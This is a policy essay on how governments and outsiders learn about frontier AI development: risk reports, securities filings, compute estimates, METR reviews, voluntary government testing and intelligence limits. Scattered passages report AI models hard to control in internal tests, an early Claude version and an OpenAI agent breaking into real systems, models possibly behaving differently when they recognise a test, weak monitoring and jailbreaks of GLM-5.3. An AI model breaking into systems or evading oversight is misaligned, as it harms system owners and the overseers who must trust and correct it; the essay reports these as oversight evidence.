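Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the risks from the company's models as of 15 July. Unlike a model card, it covers models that the company had not released. The most capable of these was known at the time only as Model 2, and Anthropic described it as slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5. The report also describes how Anthropic reviews a model before employees use it, monitors internal use and protects the weights. The 2023 order covered only the protection of weights.

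Anthropic also disclosed several of its own failures. Contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights a case where unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources, and notes that much of what Anthropic revealed was voluntary. A company that only had to answer BIS's standard questions could have withheld both failures.

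However, the filters were off for eleven months, so anyone who relied on the report learned of the problem at least eleven months after it began. Anthropic's previous risk report had come out in February. With six months between reports and training runs that normally take two to four months, a developer could train a model, use it internally and replace it before publishing anything about it.

### What a company tells investors

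Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. American securities law therefore requires it to publish audited accounts, describe its most important contracts and warn investors of the main risks. Research spending and commitments to buy computing power are the most useful figures for officials, because auditors and investors have strong reasons to check them.

These figures reveal much less than a training report would. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, $1 billion buys 500 million hours on an H100, enough for about 7 × 10^26 operations. A company could use those for seven runs at the old threshold, dozens of smaller ones, or experiments. Calvin counts $500 billion in computing deals at Anthropic. Officials can infer from such a total that the company plans to train very large models, but not when. Google's and Meta's accounts are even less informative, because their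 AI spending appears alongside the costs of huge advertising businesses.

Going public may help more in revealing what has gone wrong. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 give a listed company four business days to disclose a cyberattack once it decides that the attack matters to investors. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be an obvious candidate for disclosure, but a model deceiving its developer might not be.

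Investors often push companies to disclose more, but Anthropic's investors will have little power to do so. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) that a single share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

### The transparency index

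The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly Stanford-led study, measures how much developers disclose. Its researchers score companies out of 100 across 15 areas, including data acquisition, model access and monitoring after release. A company can score high by publishing a lot even if its models are unsafe.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the drop may come from the index's new indicators and its first-time inclusion of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Meta's missing technical report and Google's late one suggest that some large developers had also become less open. Exceptions included AI21 Labs, which rose from near the bottom of the ranking in 2023 to near the top.

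Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They disclosed more about their tests of abilities and risks, but often explained their methods poorly. The public record is therefore strongest on what models can do and weakest on the scale of training, which was the easiest thing for the government to ask about under the 2023 order.

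The averages also hide a large difference between kinds of company. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that four companies that sell to other businesses scored about five times as many points on average, in the section on how developers build their models, as the nine that sell wholly or partly to consumers. Business customers may insist on documentation before they buy. The best-known chatbot makers sell to consumers too, so the developers that officials most want to follow are mostly in the less open group.

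Bommasani and colleagues likewise found "systemic opacity in key areas" in their report for California. This is weak confirmation, because Bommasani also works on the index.

### How outsiders estimate a secret training run

When a developer doesn't disclose how many operations a training run used, researchers at groups such as Epoch AI try to estimate the number. If they know something about the hardware, they can work from that.

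1. Identify the cluster from company statements, press reports or satellite images.
2. Estimate how many of its chips the developer used for this run.
3. Limit the possible dates. The run cannot have started before the cluster opened or finished after the model came out.
4. Assume a realistic share of the chips' peak speed.
5. Multiply these together, using low and high values for each to get a range.

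Suppose a company has between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s. It may have used anywhere from a quarter to all of them, for two to four months, at 30 to 50 per cent of their peak speed. The lowest possible total is about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, and the highest is 5.2 × 10^26, about 27 times as many. The true total is unlikely to be at either end, because all the guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. But the middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is almost exactly 10^26, the order's threshold, so officials would have little idea whether such a run was above it.

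Researchers can also estimate training compute with a simple formula that multiplies the number of active weights by the amount of training text. Developers of closed models usually keep both numbers secret. Prices and response speeds give some indication of the first, since a model with more active weights costs more to run and tends to answer more slowly. Researchers largely guess the amount of text from more open models. If both guesses are twice the true value, the estimate is four times too high. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning.

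Without useful information about either hardware or design, a researcher can reason backwards from test scores. Ho and colleagues' formula relating capability to compute can be turned round to give the number of operations, F:

ln(F) = (C − b) / k

C is the model's capability, b the quality of the training methods and k the benefit of more compute. The estimate depends heavily on b. At Ho and colleagues' central rate of progress, the estimate will be about six times too high if a developer's methods are a year ahead of what the researcher assumes.

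Kaplan said in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. This may be partly because some estimates assumed that Anthropic needed as much compute as its rivals to reach the same scores, when it needed less. Estimates based on hardware could also be too high if they counted chips that were serving customers or running experiments as part of a training run.

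Outside estimates are good when a developer publishes the main inputs, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. They are least reliable for the companies that publish least. The estimates also cannot provide advance warning, because researchers normally start work on them after a model is released.

### What METR read and the public did not

METR has compared some of Anthropic's public claims with the private evidence behind them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

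The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official with only the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly, however carefully they read it. The reviewers called their work fairly lightweight, and it covered only one section of one company's report. Outsiders can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was. Still, the review is direct evidence that a confidential document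 can change an expert's view on a matter of safety.

Anthropic also wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

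METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low.

METR had much better access when it investigated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast.

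Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. This worry is reasonable, and publishing the details might well have made the race between companies more dangerous. But without them, the public has to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

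METR had also planned for its investigation to check how Anthropic divided its computing between improving capabilities and working on safety. Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had no power to insist, whereas BIS could probably have demanded the figures under the Defense Production Act. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

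Even private documents do not always contain enough evidence to assess a risk. METR had also seen non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. Making a company hand over its evidence is less useful if the company hasn't collected enough of it.

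### Models that stay inside the company

Developers normally publish a model card when they release a model, so a company that keeps a model to itself may never publish one. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

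OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. If the companies permanently withhold their best models, model cards will describe only their weaker ones.

The gap between internal and public models is hard to measure from outside. In Kaplan's charts, Anthropic's newest internal model is 6.9 points ahead of its best public one. OpenAI's o1 was 15.5 points ahead of GPT-4o on the same index, so 6.9 points seems modest for a model described as far more powerful. Axios's sources may have had other models in mind, or the index may understate the difference. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models score so highly that there is little room to show improvement.

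For its investigation, METR obtained the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa calls these dates among the most useful in the assessment because they put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Governments could ask for them too. Companies could provide them in almost no time, and they would show how long employees had been using a model before anyone outside heard of it.

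### Whether publication can replace confidential reports

The great advantage of publication over reports to BIS is that everyone gets the information at once. The Defense Production Act stops BIS from publishing what companies submit, so officials in Japan or Brazil would have depended on American willingness to share it. But they could read about Model 2 on the same day as everyone else, in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

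Governments also do not have to rely on one office to understand the reports it receives. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that an agency handling such reports needs good information security, technical skill, the power to act and independence. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. BIS never showed publicly that it had learned anything from its 2024 survey, whereas outsiders had analyzed Anthropic's August report in detail within weeks.

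Cotra adds that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If a reviewer only declares a company safe, it is hard to tell a friendly or incompetent review from a good one. Scientists outside the industry can tell them apart if they see the evidence, and they have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal things the developer did not know. In August 2026, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found some that an earlier search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they included a January case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real computer system during a test. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A duty to report incidents would not have revealed this case in January,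 because Anthropic didn't know about it then.

Developers seem more willing to disclose weaknesses in their oversight of AI agents than the methods that make their models better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

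Publishing plans for future training runs would reveal to competitors what a company is building and help thieves choose a target. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that developers share details of current and upcoming runs only with governments. Test results, incidents and safety measures would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers that share their own. The boundary between the two kinds of information is not always clear, since a better way to control a model can also make it more useful. But the division is sensible, and under it publication could not replace reports to governments about the scale and timing of training.

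Where companies already publish on a subject, a government could ask for the private version of the document. Anthropic had already written an internal risk report when METR reviewed it, so sending it to an agency would have taken very little extra work. The agency would need secure storage and staff who could understand the report.

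## Voluntary testing before release

If a developer lets a government test its model, the government does not have to rely on the developer's documents. Two American developers had agreed to such tests when Trump ended the training reports in January 2025, and five had by May 2026. Testing has grown more than any other source of information since the reports ended. The main testing arrangements differ in what they give the government.

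| Arrangement | Companies | What the government receives | Length of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements, from August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI; from May 2026 also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Not public |
| UK AI Security Institute, from 2023 | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Models, usually before release | Not public |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409, from August 2026 | Any developer that chooses to take part | Models with strong hacking abilities | Up to 30 days |
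| White House accord, from September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia | Nothing, under the terms reported so far | None |

### The American agreements

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading developers to promise safety tests before release, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note for the law firm Skadden. Those promises did not give the government access to the models for its own testing. Anthropic and OpenAI went further in August 2024 by making agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

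Under Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with Trump's instruction that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

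The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest public description of what testers receive. Developers frequently give them models with some or all safeguards removed. This matters because a released model may refuse to write a computer virus even though it could write an effective one. Testers who see only refusals learn how well the safeguards work, but not what someone could do with stolen weights.

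The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and experts from across the government can take part. This is particularly useful for subjects like nuclear weapons, where companies can't write realistic tests because the necessary facts are secret.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list the models or say how long testers usually have with one. The total may include tests done after release, which the agreements also cover.

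The public has seen few of the results. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 within weeks of each model's release. By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Unless the government publishes its test results, outsiders have to trust its testing without being able to check it.

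### British access, and how it lapsed

Britain set up its AI Security Institute after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. The institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and possible misuse. It too relies on developers' consent, although Levi and colleagues consider the government's role in testing more firmly established in Britain than under the American framework.

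On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British testers until American authorities had examined them. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

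The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which summarises a Telegraph report of 11 October. Developers can again give the institute early access without defying the White House.

Britain would have had no right to see the American training reports either, so it lost nothing when Trump revoked the reporting requirement. But testing by agreement has a weakness. A request from a third party was apparently enough to interrupt the British tests, even though neither company had publicly objected to them. A country whose frontier models come from abroad depends on the developers' home government as well as on the developers.

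### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed this order on 2 June 2026, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The administration had come to power promising to leave AI alone. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, it changed course after developers built models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, that could find software flaws extremely quickly.

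The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following system.

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
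2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development will be covered.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which use the model to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Every step except creating the benchmark depends on the developer's agreement. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply.

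A threshold based on ability avoids the main problem with the old threshold of 10^26 operations, which was that capable models could fall below it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, but the NSA could still designate any that were good enough at hacking. But the new threshold excludes a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if it is poor at hacking, whereas the 2023 order covered both dangers. CAISI's agreements are not limited to hacking, so they may fill some of this gap.

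Secrecy makes the threshold harder to apply. Previously, a developer could calculate before a run whether it would pass 10^26 operations. Now, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. Secrecy also has advantages. A published benchmark could reveal which attacks the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because their governments may not want them to submit models to an American spy agency.

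### The unpublished framework

Three days before the 1 August deadline, it was still unclear how the reviews would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether taking part was really voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials met the deadline, but they did not publish the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

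Even the companies that are supposed to follow the framework may not have a copy. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the framework, the White House shared a draft, received the companies' edits, and presented the final version at a meeting in early August. It did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so those present have had to rely largely on memory.

The companies' main complaint is about the definition of a covered model. One person told Axios that the government had in effect said developers would know a new frontier model when they were making one. They were also unsure how to approach the government and who would review their models. The NSA's benchmark could settle whether a particular model is covered, but a developer has to contact the government to find out. Two honest developers with similar models could therefore decide differently about whether to come forward. If a company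 stays away, outsiders cannot tell whether it ignored the framework or read it differently.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American companies' open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. The exemption is strange from a safety standpoint, because a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so a test before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The administration may want to help American open-weight developers compete with Chinese ones, which the framework could not compel to take part. CAISI can test any open-weight model after its release, as it did with the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025, but by then anyone else can download the model too.

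The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm. This omission became obvious after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Who the testers work for

CAISI was meant to be the industry's main contact in the government, but the White House has become more involved in running it. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later made the request about British testers. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report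 to Kratsios and Cairncross.

By November, some CAISI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The tiny centre had no permanent leader, although a new director, Chris Fall, had announced the agreements only six months earlier.

Closer ties between testers and the White House could bring test results to senior officials faster. But the White House also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and testers who report to it may find it harder to deliver bad news about a leading company's model. If the results stay secret, outsiders won't be able to tell whether testers are holding back.

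### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. Neither of the announcements about CAISI's agreements mentions Meta. Microsoft has a testing agreement, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) does not list it as a signatory.

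The accord contains four steps. Three are for the companies to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and create a committee of each company's board to consider the auditors' reports. The fourth may be protections against unintended access to systems, which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

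None of these steps sends anything to the government. The auditors report to the company's own board, so officials would have to ask for a copy of the report. Asking might be worthwhile, because a good audit of internal controls could cover how a company protects its weights and what its employees do with unreleased models, and testing reveals little about either. While the Defense Production Act is in force, BIS could probably demand the reports.

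Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the year's hacking incidents, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

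The accord allows that its steps may later become law. The administration soon made a firmer demand when Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### Testing compared with training reports

CAISI's testing reveals more about what a model can do than the training reports did. The 2023 order relied on tests that each company chose and ran itself, but CAISI can give every model the same test and see the results directly. It can also test for dangers that the developer has not thought of or would prefer not to investigate.

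A test can prove that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Testers may ask in the wrong way, give the model too little computing power for a hard problem, or run out of time. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. And a developer may keep training the model after handing over a copy, so the public gets a somewhat different model from the one the testers saw.

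The greatest loss is time. The developer in the earlier example plans in April to start a large run in September. Under BIS's proposed system, its first detailed answers would have arrived around the middle of May. If the run takes three months, and later training and the company's own tests take another two, the model is ready for trusted partners at the beginning of February. If government testers get the full 30 days before then, they first see the model in early January, more than seven months after BIS would have heard of the plan.

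Executive Order 14409 lets a developer approach the government sooner by asking whether a model under development is covered. Regular contact with CAISI may give officials an informal idea of upcoming models. But both depend on what the developer chooses to disclose, and a rival with no agreement need not disclose anything.

Testers do not need to know how many chips a developer used or how many operations the training run took, so testing reveals little about hardware and scale. It reveals little more about the protection of weights, because the order requires safeguards for models in the government's hands but does not cover how securely the developer stores its own copies. Testers also have no particular reason to hear of a theft or an accident inside the company.

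The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the company may never reach the testers. By May 2026, CAISI had nevertheless tested some models that developers had kept internal, so officials knew those models existed, as they would have from a training report. But testers cannot tell from access to a model whether the developer's employees are using it, how many of them have it, or what they have let it do. CAISI could ask, but the developer would not have to answer.

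### How voluntary the testing is

Developers can legally refuse testing. Executive Order 14409 has no penalty for staying out, and bills that would make testing compulsory have not passed. A White House official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, which republishes CNBC's report).

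The same report gives reasons to doubt this. In June the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. OpenAI limited new models to trusted partners at the government's request. According to one person familiar with the plans, the government would have to explicitly approve each early partner for future releases.

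The order's ban on licensing only stops officials from treating the section on testing as authority to require licenses. They can still pressure developers to accept tests, because a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal authority, including export controls and the Defense Production Act. A developer that declines a test still has to deal with a government that can restrict its foreign sales.

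The government is also a large customer. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out of the framework may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or early access to others' models. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon showed how severe government pressure can be when it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Axios describes as an effective blacklisting. Ropes & Gray expects more gradual pressure, in which most companies adopt the voluntary practices and these become a standard that the rest depart from at their own risk.

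However, these examples do not show the government punishing a refusal to test. Anthropic already had a testing agreement, in place since 2024, at the time of both the blacklisting and the block on its models. No developer is publicly known to have been penalized for refusing a test. Testing is legally voluntary, but the term is misleading about companies' bargaining position because they cannot be sure what will follow if they refuse. They also cannot be sure what will follow if they agree, which weakens their incentive to cooperate.

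No one seems to have measured whether pressure of this kind makes developers more open or more guarded. Sources at leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps", and a developer that fears a ban has good reason to give testers a working model and plenty of help. But if a test result could delay a release worth billions of dollars, the developer also has reason to hand the model over late, argue that it isn't covered, and avoid writing down anything alarming unless it has to.

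The effect of pressure probably depends on the kind of information. Pressure should improve access to models that are about to come out, because a developer can't easily fake a model when testers can see how it performs and compare it with the version that later goes on sale. A developer can much more easily leave out its plans for the next training run, security weaknesses and accidents inside the company, and it may share less about them if it expects officials to use the information against it.

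Pressuring developers at release could also encourage them to keep models internal for longer. A company that uses its best model for its own research gets much of the benefit without waiting 30 days or arguing over trusted partners. The government would then know less about the models it can't test, although it would have more influence over those it already can.

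## Intelligence agencies and company insiders

Foreign developers training in their own countries never had to send training reports, so the US government lost no information about them when the reporting requirement ended in January 2025. It had relied on intelligence work, export enforcement and tests of released models to learn about them. The reports did cover American developers, and intelligence agencies cannot lawfully spy on those companies to make up for the loss. Employees sometimes give officials or journalists information that their companies have not disclosed.

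### What American agencies are told to collect

Presidents of both parties have told the intelligence agencies to follow foreign AI. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 ordered a review of intelligence priorities so that agencies would pay more attention to foreign threats to American AI and chipmaking. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agencies to work with CAISI, the Energy Department and the White House to prioritise intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security.

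The detailed priorities and the results are classified. An intercepted message or a well-placed source could in principle answer any of the seven questions about a Chinese model, including when it will be ready, but there are many companies to watch. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models, and a source inside one of them may know little about the others.

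Some useful information is public. The Beijing developer Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million, which would not pay for much frontier training. But its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by July, so it could probably raise far more from investors.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

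Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so CAISI can test them without asking. It downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai had no opportunity to give the testers a special version.

CAISI combines the results of many tests, much as Ho and colleagues did, and expresses each model's capability in points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

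CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites that assessment alongside the team's own tests for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's figures for the model.

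| Model | Assessment published | What the government testers found | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Results that implied a gap of about two months |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to a model from six months earlier, and in hacking to one from four months earlier | Coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
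| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Full control of the target in 0 of 41 hacking tasks, against an average of 20 for the best models | No figure in the assessment |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking | 54.4 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench, against 78.0 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 |

The gap between CAISI's results and the developers' own depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a public set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or by accident, and can choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance. The difference in scores does not prove cheating, because DeepSeek's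 model may simply be worse at long programming tasks.

There is some reason to suspect that politics influences CAISI's work. When NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick credited Trump's plan and declared that "American AI dominates". That evaluation found the Chinese models behind on cost as well as performance. But in May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, which weakens that suspicion. Britain's AISI also provides a partial check. It found in July 2026 that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the frontier had narrowed from the six to ten months it had measured for models released in early and mid-2025.

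As with the tests of American models, officials learn what a model can do but little about the other six questions, although they can count the weights. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also limited CAISI and the British institute to selected tests. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, American officials would lose much of their best evidence.

### How outsiders misjudged Chinese progress

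DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the AI order. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, as investors realised that a Chinese company was much closer to the frontier than they had thought. Many people then overestimated DeepSeek, taking its figure of about $5.6 million as the whole cost of catching up. That figure covered only the final training run of the underlying model, V3, and left out earlier research and experiments.

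A rule like the 2023 order would have missed V3 even if it had applied in China. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the order's threshold. It is not publicly known whether American intelligence agencies were as surprised as investors.

Estimates of the AI gap between the US and China still vary widely. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described major Chinese advances in July. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months. These claims can all be roughly right because they measure different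 things. On an easy test where all models score close to 100, a model many months behind may trail by only 3 percentage points, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in mathematics.

A measurement of the lag can also go out of date quickly. In July, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint British and American tests. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for its successor. Different testers produced the two figures, so the comparison is rough, but an official who relied on the July result would have badly underestimated the next model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

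Z.ai itself gave a little warning. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing its new model's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws.

### Why agencies cannot spy on American developers

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, sets the basic rules for American intelligence work. It protects "United States persons", which include citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company. Agencies may collect information about them only in certain categories, such as public information, information given with consent, and foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic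 activities of United States persons, such as an American company's plan to train a model in Texas.

Surveillance law also limits what agencies can collect. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs a court order to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, covers foreigners abroad and forbids officials to target Americans, or to target a foreigner to reach a particular American. The FBI can use national security letters to demand some records without a judge's approval, but these are limited to communications, financial and credit records and don't include research plans.

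Intelligence agencies may still learn about American developers by accident. If the NSA intercepts Chinese hackers discussing stolen model weights, it can warn the FBI, which can alert the company. Spying on foreign targets is therefore a legitimate way to learn of thefts, and perhaps the only way when the victim has not noticed. But officials cannot lawfully use it as a pretext for finding out when the company's next model will be ready.

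### Lawful ways to learn from companies

Agencies can collect much more if the developer agrees. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023, partly to help American companies protect their models from foreign theft. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, to test what Anthropic's models know about such weapons. Through such partnerships, officials may learn a lot about how a company protects its weights and what its models can do, but they learn about future training runs only if the company mentions them.

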